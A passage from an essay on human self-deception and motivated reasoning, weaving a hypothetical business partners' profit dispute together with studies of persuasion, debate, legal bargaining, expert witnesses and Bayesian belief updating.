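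Lewens argues that Trivers defines self-deception too loosely. Trivers sometimes says that a self-deceiver keeps the truth in the unconscious mind and the falsehood in the conscious one, but elsewhere he allows that the mind may store only the falsehood. Lewens concludes that Trivers is actually counting as self-deception any error that reliably benefits the person who makes it. An orchid that looks and smells like a female insect deceives the male without any intent to do so. Evolution could likewise give people useful errors without anyone, or any part of their own minds, intending to fool them.

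Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of self-deception either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), they dispute even whether it is intentional. But on even a loose definition, Trivers would have to show that the pilot handled the evidence unevenly and wasn't just careless.

### Paying people to persuade

About forty years passed before Trivers, a theorist, and his colleagues published a direct test. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) measured how people gathered information for a persuasive task. According to Scientific American, the experimenters asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus for speeches that worked. They told some participants to make Mark likable, others to make him unlikable, and the rest to convey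 whatever impression they formed.

The participants learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some saw him behave well at first, recycling and returning a lost wallet, and then gradually worse, until he was catcalling and punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Those who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if the good behaviour came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The pattern was reversed for those who had to make him look bad.

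All the steps in Trivers's argument appear here in the right order, but the last one is the weakest. The experimenters controlled each person's task and the order of the videos, but not what anyone believed. Someone who stopped watching early thought Mark was nicer, but also had only nice things to write about. Their speech may have been better because the material was simpler, whatever they thought of him.

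Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with this problem by shifting people's beliefs at random. In Munich, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had come in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win money for an accurate answer.

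Those who expected to do some persuading put their chances at 62 per cent on average, and the others at 57.8 per cent. This result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant if one person, whose estimate was 5 per cent, is left out. But the gap was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8 per cent against 54.4.

Since exactly half of each group is in the top two, people with accurate beliefs would average 50 per cent. In the first experiment, people who did not know they would have to persuade anyone were already almost eight points too confident, and the prospect of persuading added about four more. The initial overconfidence may be a habit formed in situations such as job interviews, but the experiment explains only the smaller, additional part.

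Before they met the employers, the would-be persuaders saw a ball drawn by computer from one of two virtual urns. Its colour correctly showed whether they were in the top two three quarters of the time, so luck alone made some people more confident than others. Each then sat opposite four employers in turn and spoke a single sentence, giving the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. For each extra point of private confidence, employers rated the speaker's chances about a third of a point higher.

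Part of the effect arose because confident people named higher numbers, but it remained when Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the number each speaker gave. Something in the face or voice of people who believed what they were saying made them more convincing, as Trivers's argument requires.

In a third of the sessions, the employers had first taken a three-minute lesson in detecting lies. The experimenters expected sincere confidence to matter more to these employers. Taken at face value, the results suggest that it didn't matter to them at all, and that they could tell who had done well. But very few contestants in these sessions got misleading feedback, so it was hard to separate confidence from ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele say they report the result only for full disclosure. The test is worth repeating properly, because a listener who can recognize ability won't be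 fooled even by a sincere boaster.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found a similar pattern when people persuaded others in writing. Participants who expected to have to convince others that they had done well on a test were more likely to overestimate their scores. When they could look for information about their performance, they looked where they were likely to find good news. Their extra confidence made them more persuasive. But the effect on confidence was small, about two thirds of one answer on a scale that ran to 31.

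Scientific American reports that von Hippel and others followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years to study the effects of overconfidence. Overconfidence predicted neither better mental health nor better performance in sport or schoolwork, which counts against the common view that people flatter themselves to feel good or try harder. Boys who overrated their athletic ability did become more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that intelligence may have mattered less than sport to teenage boys. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

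### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Nobody can rerun the workshop's year with Ruth at the bench and Karim looking after the customers, but organisers of debating competitions assign speakers at random to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment to test whether people come to believe a case because they have to argue it.

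They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and filled in a survey just before they spoke. One motion expressed regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. For that motion, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the passport-free Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A figure above 35 per cent would have helped the side arguing for the motion.

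The survey also asked debaters how the same motion would do in the other rooms, where other people were debating it. This question required them to judge the strength of the case rather than their own skill. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions. Finally, they divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one whose cause supported one side of the debate.

Before the draw, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. Fifteen minutes after it, their beliefs were 7.2 points apart on a 100-point scale, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. Their confidence that their side would win in the other rooms differed by 5.9 points. The difference in their charitable donations was not statistically significant. In the online competitions, the adjudicators also answered the factual questions, and their average answer fell between those of the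 two groups, so both sides had moved.

The debaters had years of practice in arguing either side of a question, and they knew their side had been assigned at random. The more experienced half shifted their views on the facts only about half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted just as much. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The adjudicators, most of whom had been debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap on the facts by about a third. So the bias persists in a community whose members know that it affects at least other people.

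The debate itself didn't close the gap between the two sides. After an hour of argument they were 5.1 points apart on the facts and, in the online competitions, 7.9 points apart in confidence. Neither gap had changed by a statistically significant amount. A halving of the factual gap would probably have been detected, but a smaller fall could have been missed. The debaters had been listening, since they could name more arguments for the other side than before. The factual disagreement between left-wing and right-wing debaters also narrowed, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Debaters seem to have given ground on their politics but not on the position they were there to defend.

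This is awkward for Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge others' arguments well. They could fairly reply that a debating competition is a poor test of open-mindedness, because debaters can't win by changing sides. Schwardmann and colleagues also say that their results may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement. But courtrooms, parliaments and, by now, the workshop are more like the competition than like a friendly discussion.

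The shift was about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects were larger because journals prefer striking results and researchers pick topics on which people are easy to move. The shift also varied widely between motions. The factual gap was more than three times the average on whether to hire private military companies to fight terrorism, but there was hardly any on several other motions.

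### Adaptation or by-product

The debaters came to believe their own case, but that doesn't prove Trivers's theory that they did so because belief would help them persuade. They may instead have spent 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side, then judged the case by the arguments they had in mind. Mercier and Sperber favour something like this explanation, in which self-persuasion is a by-product of one-sided reasoning. The title of Zhang and Rand (2025), *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, states the distinction.

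In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett set out what it would take to show that evolution had designed people to hold false beliefs. The beliefs must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, and they must be real beliefs, not just a policy of acting cautiously. The false belief itself must also have been useful, which rules out beliefs that are merely a side effect of something useful. Their example of such a side effect is the wing mirrors on some cars, which make everything look farther away than it is. The designers wanted a wider view and accepted the distortion that came with it.

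A debater's one-sided belief could easily come from having thought of more arguments for that side. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence but only 14 per cent of the shift in beliefs about the facts. That leaves a good deal for Trivers's theory of self-deception to explain, though the number of arguments is a crude measure of what debaters were thinking.

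If Trivers is right, believing their case should also help debaters win. Debaters whose earlier beliefs agreed with the side they drew got slightly higher marks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues call this evidence only indicative and say their experiment can't separate Trivers's theory from the by-product explanation, since a useful by-product would produce the same results.

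McKay and Dennett considered a range of candidates, and the only false beliefs that met their requirements were positive illusions, the unrealistically favourable views that people hold of themselves and their prospects. The Munich experiments also give Trivers his best support on beliefs of this kind. Ruth's conviction that she really built the business could be a positive illusion. Her theory of profit is not one, because it isn't a belief about herself, and it needs no special explanation if she has simply spent the week thinking of reasons for it.

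Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that he doubts the theory even for overconfidence, which he thinks may backfire in the long run. The Munich employers met each speaker for a few seconds and never had to work with any of them. But Ruth's staff see her every day and will eventually find out how many customers she brings in.

### The market for rationalisations

Trivers's self-deceiver must find reasons and fool herself, all on her own, before she can fool anyone else. The philosopher Dan Williams noticed that other people can do much of this work for her. *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams 2022) begins with the fact that people want to hold some beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. A belief may be comforting, or it may excuse someone from doing something unpleasant, as when an addict denies having a problem. The believer may gain by spreading it, which is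 Trivers's case, or it may show loyalty to a group.

People can't just decide to believe something, however much they want to. No sum of money would get anybody to believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to bear on whether a belief is true, a requirement that Williams calls the rationalisation constraint. He draws on Kunda and cites research showing that people flatter themselves less about traits that have an objective test. He suspects that the constraint exists because people may have to defend their beliefs in argument, though he calls this a conjecture.

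Williams argues that people who want to believe something can get their justifications from others, whereas psychologists usually assume that they have to find their own. If many people want to believe the same thing, others can make a living by supplying reasons for it, just as a few farmers grow food for everyone else. Their customers reward them with money, or with attention and status.

It is easier to believe what we like when justifications for it already exist. Ruth didn't invent the idea that profit is the return on money at risk. Investors have had an obvious reason to like it for generations, and many able people have set it out for them, so she could find it on Sunday. If she had needed to come up with a theory herself, she might have failed and settled for less. Karim's idea that profit comes from work has had its own admirers. Neither idea is wrong just because people wanted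 to believe it.

A rationalisation needn't contain anything false, and a falsehood that customers recognise is useless to them because it can't justify anything. Williams cites a study which found that American newspapers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to scandals involving Republican politicians, and those with mainly Republican readers did the opposite. All the scandals could have been real. Suppliers also have to present themselves as impartial, since nobody knowingly buys a rationalisation. They may believe they are impartial, and the market will work just as well if they do.

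Competition makes things worse in one respect. In most markets it gives customers better goods at lower prices, and Williams expects it to do the same for justifications, with the cleverest advocates succeeding most. The arguments that reach Ruth have already beaten weaker arguments for the same conclusion. They will seem strong to her, but so could the arguments for many conclusions she rejects.

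The evidence for such markets comes mostly from politics and is suggestive at best. People prefer news that agrees with them, but Williams acknowledges that they might simply trust sources that seem to have been right before. He thinks other findings are harder to explain this way. Partisans will give up money to avoid hearing the other side. Many Republican voters accepted their party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media went on supplying reasons why the Democrats were a threat. This suggests voters cared less about the policies than about being right to support their party.

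He also cites a study in which people accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party but supported the party as much as before. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with ten reasons for supporting a party can lose one and still reasonably support it. Williams describes the article as speculative and says many of its claims need more research.

Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), a short essay on the same ideas, draws a fairly hopeful conclusion. If people deceive themselves because others reward them for it, others could reward something better. Little could be done if they did it because reality was painful, since reality will go on being painful. The essay's examples of unfounded belief include bizarre conspiracies and strange supernatural forces, and one reader commented underneath that the list itself had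 "a whiff of 'signalling'".

### Propagandists by instinct

In a later essay, *The Stench of Propaganda Clings to Everything*, Williams (2025) extends the suspicion to everybody, including the reader. The essay uses "propaganda" broadly, for any communication with some purpose other than informing the audience. Tobacco companies that sowed doubt about the dangers of smoking were propagandists in this sense, but so are well-meaning parents who tell their children that Father Christmas is watching, and well-meaning activists who exaggerate a real danger to rouse people who don't care. Some propaganda is mainly for show. Someone who gives five reasons why a cause is important may convince nobody, but still lets everyone know that they think it is important.

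Williams argues that humans do this instinctively because they have always gained by influencing what others think of them. They choose flattering photographs for dating profiles and describe their decisions in ways that make them look good. He says readers who reflect on this should become much more confident that they are propagandists themselves and that propaganda has powerfully distorted their beliefs.

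The first of these conclusions is easy to accept because the definition is so broad. It covers anyone who shapes a belief for a further purpose, even if everything they say is true. A doctor who accurately describes lung cancer to frighten a patient out of smoking therefore counts as a propagandist.

The second conclusion needs evidence about how propaganda affects the people who produce and hear it. The debating competitions provide some, and the seven-point gap between the two sides is hardly a powerful distortion. But the debaters were assigned sides at random, prepared for fifteen minutes and might have to argue the other side in the next round. Ruth, by contrast, has had a year to prepare her case, and two thirds of the money in the business is hers.

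## How an interest changes a conclusion without a lie

Ruth could reach her £60,000 without telling herself anything false. To work out who deserves what, she has to decide what to ask, where to look for the answer, when to stop looking, how carefully to check what she finds and what standard to apply. Nobody can reason without making these decisions, and a wish can influence any of them without her noticing.

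### Where a wish gets in

On the Sunday after the quarrel, Ruth asks herself what investors usually get. The question is sensible, and an honest answer favours her. She could also have asked what a stranger would have charged to do Karim's job, or what split the two of them would have agreed on the day they opened. Honest answers to those questions might have favoured Karim, but they don't occur to her, so she reaches a conclusion that suits her without lying.

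Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, list many choices of this kind, such as which authorities to trust, which lines of argument to explore and which of one's own beliefs to examine. They add that people often make these choices only implicitly.

Ruth must also decide where to look, and she often looks in her own memory. Kunda describes experiments in which psychologists led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. Those who now had a reason to see themselves as introverts recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. All of these memories may have been accurate, since most people have enjoyed a party at some time and have also stayed at home with a book.

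In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that people bargaining in a simulated labour dispute remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. The more biased the bargainers were, the longer their strikes lasted.

People with opposing interests also choose different comparisons. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own. The unions tended to name districts that paid more. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes on this research, raises the possibility that both sides were answering strategically. A union official has good reason to call a richer district comparable, whether or not he believes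 it.

An interest can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism*, the psychologists Ditto and Lopez (1992) asked students to test their saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip could not change colour. Some students thought an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, while others thought it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept that the test had finished, and more of them repeated it.

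The students with bad news also rated the test as less accurate and came up with more unusual events in their recent lives that might have affected the result. A student who had slept badly could truthfully say so, but would have no reason to mention it after good news.

This extra care isn't always a fault. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice cream manufacturers' association that finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to a person's life. It would be sensible to check that study for mistakes. A student who feels perfectly well likewise has some reason to doubt a test result that indicates illness, so part of the difference Ditto and Lopez found may come from what the students expected rather than what they wanted.

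Finally, Ruth needs a standard for deciding what the evidence supports. In a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, people judged what was fair pay for ten hours' work when seven hours' work had earned $25. Pay strictly proportional to hours would be $35.71. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined that the other person had worked them said $30.29. Everyone had the same figures and disagreed only about how much the extra hours should count.

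People can also change their standard from one case to the next. Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss an experiment in which participants judged college applicants, some with high test scores and mediocre school records and others with the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to give more weight to test scores when a black applicant had low ones, and to the school record when that was the applicant's weakness. Either standard would be easy to defend to an admissions committee, and the committee would notice the inconsistency only if it saw both decisions.

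### What a wish cannot do

People can't bend all of these choices as far as they like, because they still need a plausible case for their conclusions. Kunda therefore holds that they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

The evidence for this constraint is that wishes usually change people's opinions only modestly. In the introversion experiments, extraverts who had come to see introversion as desirable rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. In a 1959 experiment, people who had done a boring task agreed to tell someone else that it was very enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards they rated it at 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. People who had just endorsed a law against free speech became less opposed to the law but still opposed it.

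Kunda takes these small shifts as a sign that people search their memories in a biased way. The argument is indirect, since other processes could also produce the shifts, but simple wishful thinking would not explain why they are small.

The constraint is tighter for some beliefs than for others. People flatter themselves less about traits that have an objective test, and Kunda reports that they also do so less when experimenters define a vague trait, such as sensitivity, for them. Without a set definition, people can define the trait by whatever they are good at. Ruth can't persuade herself that she worked more hours than Karim, because the office has the timesheets, but she has more room to conclude that she contributed more, because "contribution" can be defined in many ways.

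Kunda's constraint also makes it harder for people to recognise their own motivated conclusions. Because Ruth has had to find a case that satisfies her, she can give it to anyone who asks. She has also found some of the evidence a little hard to reconcile with her conclusion, so reaching it feels to her like discovering something.

### Ten customers

A small calculation shows how much a reasoner can change a conclusion without misreporting anything. Suppose Ruth falsely believes that most customers come to the workshop because of her. Ten customers have each made a remark that bears on this belief, and each remark independently has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. Four support Ruth's belief and six count against it, which is the most likely result when the belief is false.

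If Ruth begins by thinking that her belief is as likely to be true as false, the odds are 1 to 1. A remark in her favour should multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a remark against her should divide them by 1.5. After four of one and six of the other, the odds are

1.5⁴ / 1.5⁶ = 1 / 1.5² = 4/9,

which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Weighing the remarks fairly, Ruth should think her belief is probably false.

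But she looks hard at the six unwelcome remarks and finds something wrong with three of them. One customer had only just moved to the area, one was annoyed about a late delivery, and Karim was standing next to the third. These are real faults, so she leaves out all three remarks. She now has four remarks for her belief and three against, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 per cent. She now thinks a false belief is more likely true than not, although she hasn't misreported any remark and has done the arithmetic correctly.

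The error came from being stricter with the unwelcome remarks than with the welcome ones. If she had examined the four welcome remarks just as hard and left out two, she would have had two for and three against, or 40 per cent, which is still on the right side. Checking her three criticisms one by one wouldn't help Karim much, because each was fair, and he would have to ask about the remarks she kept.

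Ruth could go further wrong without leaving anything out. Suppose she keeps all ten remarks but treats each welcome one as 65 per cent likely to be right, which is slightly too high, and each unwelcome one as 55 per cent likely, which is slightly too low. Hardly anyone would notice a five-point error in judging a single remark, yet she would end up 78 per cent confident. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make the same point about philosophy, where a slight bias on each of many questions can lead someone to a very different position from that of an unbiased person.

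More evidence would make matters worse. If Ruth heard a hundred remarks in the same proportions and went on dismissing half of the unwelcome ones, she would be about 98 per cent sure that her belief was true, while a fair reasoner would be almost certain that it was false.

Stopping early has a different effect. Suppose Ruth hears the remarks one at a time and stops as soon as those in her favour are one ahead. Her belief is false, but if she is willing to listen for long enough, this will happen two times in three, and she will then be 60 per cent confident. That is the right amount of confidence for someone in her position. True beliefs always get ahead sooner or later, and false ones do so two times in three, so if the two kinds are equally common, 60 per cent of the beliefs that get ahead are true. By stopping early she misses a chance to learn more, but she doesn't misjudge what she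 has learned, as she does when she checks the evidence unevenly.

Real evidence is untidier than this. Customers talk to one another, so their remarks may not be independent, and nobody knows that a remark has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Ruth has to guess how reliable each remark is, so her wishes can influence her conclusion more.

### Giving people a side

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest testing for rationalisation by asking whether a person would have found the same reasons good enough with nothing to gain. For example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, thinking that the man is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers before, and that everyone keeps the change when this happens. If she hadn't wanted the money, she presumably wouldn't have accepted these reasons, since she would have condemned anyone else who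 did the same.

Nobody can run this test on Dana, but experimenters can randomly assign people opposite interests, as the debating competitions did. If the two groups disagree after seeing the same evidence, at least one of them must be wrong.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants negotiate a settlement to a lawsuit. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. If they failed, a judge who had read the same papers set the amount. He had already decided on $30,560, but the participants didn't know this. They also had to pay legal fees for every five minutes they took. Each $10,000 in the case was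 worth one real dollar.

Before they negotiated, the participants guessed what the judge had awarded and said what they thought a neutral person would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a small bonus, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

Some pairs learned which part they would play before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Among those who knew beforehand, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Both groups wanted to win by the time they started bargaining, but only the first had wanted to win while reading. As Autor explains the hypothesis, it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

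This difference between the groups has not replicated very well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, because the result went in the same direction and participants' self-serving weighing of the arguments accounted for the whole effect. That seems generous, since explaining how an effect works is of limited use while its existence is in doubt.

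The evidence that a role affects people's predictions is stronger, because it comes from several experiments. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. On average, students playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than those playing the driver did. Nine of the 26 pairs failed to settle.

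Another 23 pairs got the same instructions, but each person also had to write down the weaknesses of his or her own side after reading the case. This reduced the average gap between their predictions to less than $5,000, and only one pair failed to settle. The sample is small, but the result fits the account of biased search well, because the students already had the unfavourable facts and only needed to be made to look at them.

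In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, simply telling people about the bias made no difference. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a similar exercise to 468 law students from twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the judge's decision less biased, but it didn't remove the bias in their views of what would be fair. Perhaps this is because a student who has written down three weaknesses can see how a judge might rule against her and prove her prediction wrong, whereas no ruling can prove that her idea of fairness is mistaken.

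Stark and Milyavsky also found that the bias was greater in students who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguous ones. They cite an earlier study in which practising lawyers remained just as overconfident after considering the weaknesses of their real cases. That study's researchers suspected that people are harder to correct when they have invested more in the outcome.

### A side without a stake

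People may become biased towards a side even when they gain nothing from it, like the debaters who drew their side by lot. So these results may not show the influence of self-interest, even though the participants stood to gain money or marks.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court case about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, another argued for the defendant, and the third played a justice. The students then predicted anonymously who would win. About half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant.

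Most of the students had known their side for well under an hour. One class had known for five days, and it was no more biased than the rest. In two classes, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect, although the groups could have been too small to reveal a moderate one.

Spamann prefers to call this "role-induced bias" rather than motivated reasoning, because people remain biased after they give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. They may just have spent their time making the facts fit together in one way. Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to reduce the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner, who offered participants €100 for correctly predicting a court's decision and found the same bias as without the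 money.

A role can also make people want a particular outcome. In a study reported in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), people investigated a university cheating case, some for the university and others for the accused student. Although they were told to be fair and objective, their judgments favoured their own side, and their roles also affected what they wished for. People seem to start caring about a side soon after they join it, so it is hard to say whether a law student who has just argued for the government still has no interest in the answer.

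The average difference may also give the wrong impression of individual students. Spamann notes that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70 per cent of them being unbiased. A critic can infer from such a result that advocates as a group lean towards their own side, but not that any particular advocate does.

### Experts and working lawyers

Students who have known a case for half an hour might be easier to sway than professionals. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard scales that courts use to judge how dangerous someone is.

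Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defense had. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so the gap didn't arise because lawyers had picked experts who already agreed with them, as they can in real trials. The gap was wider on a scale that requires judgments of personality than on one that relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. Kunda's constraint would lead us to expect this, because facts leave an expert less room to favor a client.

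Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* (Frenkel and Stark, 2016) discusses a study of more than 2,000 Californian cases that went to trial after one or both sides had refused a settlement. In 61 per cent of them, the plaintiff had turned down an offer at least as good as the eventual result. Defendants made the corresponding mistake in 24 per cent. The lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference.

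The amounts of money lost weaken what otherwise looks like strong evidence of overconfidence, particularly among plaintiffs. Plaintiffs who made this mistake lost an average of $43,100 by it, while defendants who made it lost an average of $1,140,000. In every hundred trials, plaintiffs' mistakes therefore cost them about $2.6 million in total, and defendants' mistakes cost them about $27 million, most of which presumably went to plaintiffs. A plaintiff who refuses a modest offer for a small chance of a huge award will usually regret it, but may still have been right to refuse. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group seem to have done rather well by refusing.

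Frenkel and Stark add that clients make the final decision, and that some go to court for a principle or for publicity. The figures also exclude cases that settle, so they leave out many of the people who judged their chances well.

Frenkel and Stark were more interested in a comparison between lawyers. In personal injury cases, defendants made the mistake 26 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 per cent of the time when their lawyer had also trained and worked as a mediator. For plaintiffs, the figures were 53 and 45 per cent. Perhaps people who practise seeing both sides of a dispute become better at judging their own. Lawyers who become mediators may also have been less combative in the first place. Frenkel and Stark both teach mediation, and they admit that they may be biased about its benefits.

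### Does training in argument help?

Many people who are good at arguing, unlike mediators, have had more practice defending one side than understanding both. Philosophers make a good test case, because they spend years learning to recognise bad arguments. Nietzsche thought this training had not helped them, and wrote that they "are all advocates who resent that name".

Schwitzgebel and Ellis, themselves philosophers, largely agree. They think that training in argument gives people little protection against rationalising and may even make them better at it. Experts can spot weak arguments more easily than other people, but they can also find more arguments for whatever they want to believe. An ethicist who wants to steal a library book, for example, can look for an excuse in half a dozen moral theories. Philosophical questions also seldom have answers that anyone can check, and a long argument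 usually depends at several points on what the philosopher finds plausible.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis's most uncomfortable example is Kant. He argued that women and servants should not vote because their existence was in some sense only dependent, and that a child born outside marriage was outside the protection of the law. Few philosophers have been more skilled at argument, and it is hard to believe that his arguments came before his conclusions. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Kant could have been misled by the assumptions of his time without wanting any particular answer.

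They also cite research on living philosophers, much of it from Schwitzgebel's own laboratory. In one set of experiments, the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, as it did for other people. When they then considered general principles, the philosophers were at least as likely as the others to endorse those that fitted their verdicts. This is good evidence that philosophers choose principles to suit their verdicts, but not that they do so out of self-interest, because nobody gains from the order of the dilemmas. Still, if philosophers will find a principle to defend a verdict that depended on reading order, they can probably find one for a verdict that benefits them.

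Another study compared professors' moral opinions with their behaviour. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects all showed a low to moderate match. If ethicists used their skills to excuse whatever they were going to do anyway, their opinions should have matched their conduct unusually closely. Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that all three groups appear to rationalise at about the same rate.

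The low match between professors' principles and their behaviour could also support a kinder conclusion, that they don't constantly adjust their principles to suit themselves. If they did, we would expect more of them to live up to their principles. A professor who says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak may be a hypocrite, but hasn't rationalised eating it. Franklin, by contrast, held an opinion that permitted what he ate.

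Some philosophers have also accepted conclusions they must have disliked. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention those whom Peter Singer convinced that people in rich countries should give most of their wealth to charity. The evidence therefore suggests that philosophical training doesn't remove the bias, but it is too limited to show that training makes the bias worse.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also describe a problem that honest reasoning can't easily solve. Some time after Dana keeps the $20, she sees a man called Julio keep extra change that a café worker gave him by mistake. She remembers deciding that it was all right in her own case, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is all right for Julio too. She has nothing to gain from this conclusion, and it follows from what she believes. If she checked her reasoning about Julio for self-interest, she would find none, because the self-interest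 was in an earlier decision that she no longer questions. Similarly, once Ruth has decided that profit belongs to whoever put up the money, she could apply that rule fairly to somebody else's business next year.

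## Self-interest and its rival explanations

If Ruth judges somebody else's business by her rule next year, anyone who remembers the quarrel may accuse her of self-interest again. But by then she will only be applying a belief she already holds, as people do all the time and usually should. So before we blame a one-sided judgment on self-interest, we need to know how much of it the person's existing beliefs would explain.

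### Two readers of one survey

Suppose a business student surveys the workshop's customers and reports that most of them came for Karim's furniture and not because they knew Ruth. Karim already thought this 80 per cent likely, and Ruth thought it 20 per cent likely. Neither knows the student, so they both give her an even chance of being competent. A competent student would get the right answer, while an incompetent one would be right half the time.

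Karim would have expected a competent student to report this result with a probability of 0.8, and an incompetent one with a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, says that he should now think she is competent with a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 8/13,

or about 62 per cent. For Ruth, 0.2 replaces 0.8, and the answer is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So Karim thinks the survey is probably sound and Ruth thinks it is probably worthless, and they are both reasoning correctly. People distrust their bathroom scales for the same reason when they seem to have gained two stone overnight.

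Although Ruth thinks poorly of the survey, it should still affect her opinion about the customers. The same calculation raises her estimate from 20 to 43 per cent and Karim's from 80 to 92. Their estimates are now closer, though each may well think the other is being stubborn.

They could also disagree because one trusts the student more than the other does. Suppose both were initially 50 per cent sure that the customers came for the furniture. The student is Karim's niece, and he has seen her work and is 80 per cent sure that she is competent. Ruth once saw her lose a folder of invoices and is only 20 per cent sure. After reading the report, Karim should be 90 per cent sure that the customers came for the furniture, and Ruth only 60 per cent.

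This doesn't show that Ruth is unbiased, because Bayes' rule takes her starting beliefs as given. But if self-interest influenced her original 20 per cent, it did so before she read the survey, and the way she read the survey is no evidence of it.

### Switched results and party labels

This is a problem for much of the evidence that people's politics bias their reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common experimental designs. In one, which they call outcome switching, everyone reads the same description of a study's methods, but experimenters vary the result so that it pleases some readers and annoys others. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but experimenters vary which party endorses it. If people think better of whatever suits their side, researchers conclude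 that their wishes affected their reasoning.

That conclusion follows only if the switch changed nothing relevant except what people wished to believe. But a new result also changes how well the study fits what readers expected, just as the student's result did for Ruth and Karim. Readers also learn something about a source from an endorsement, and they may have good reason to trust or distrust that source. The same objection applies to the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, in which each side found fault with the study it disagreed with.

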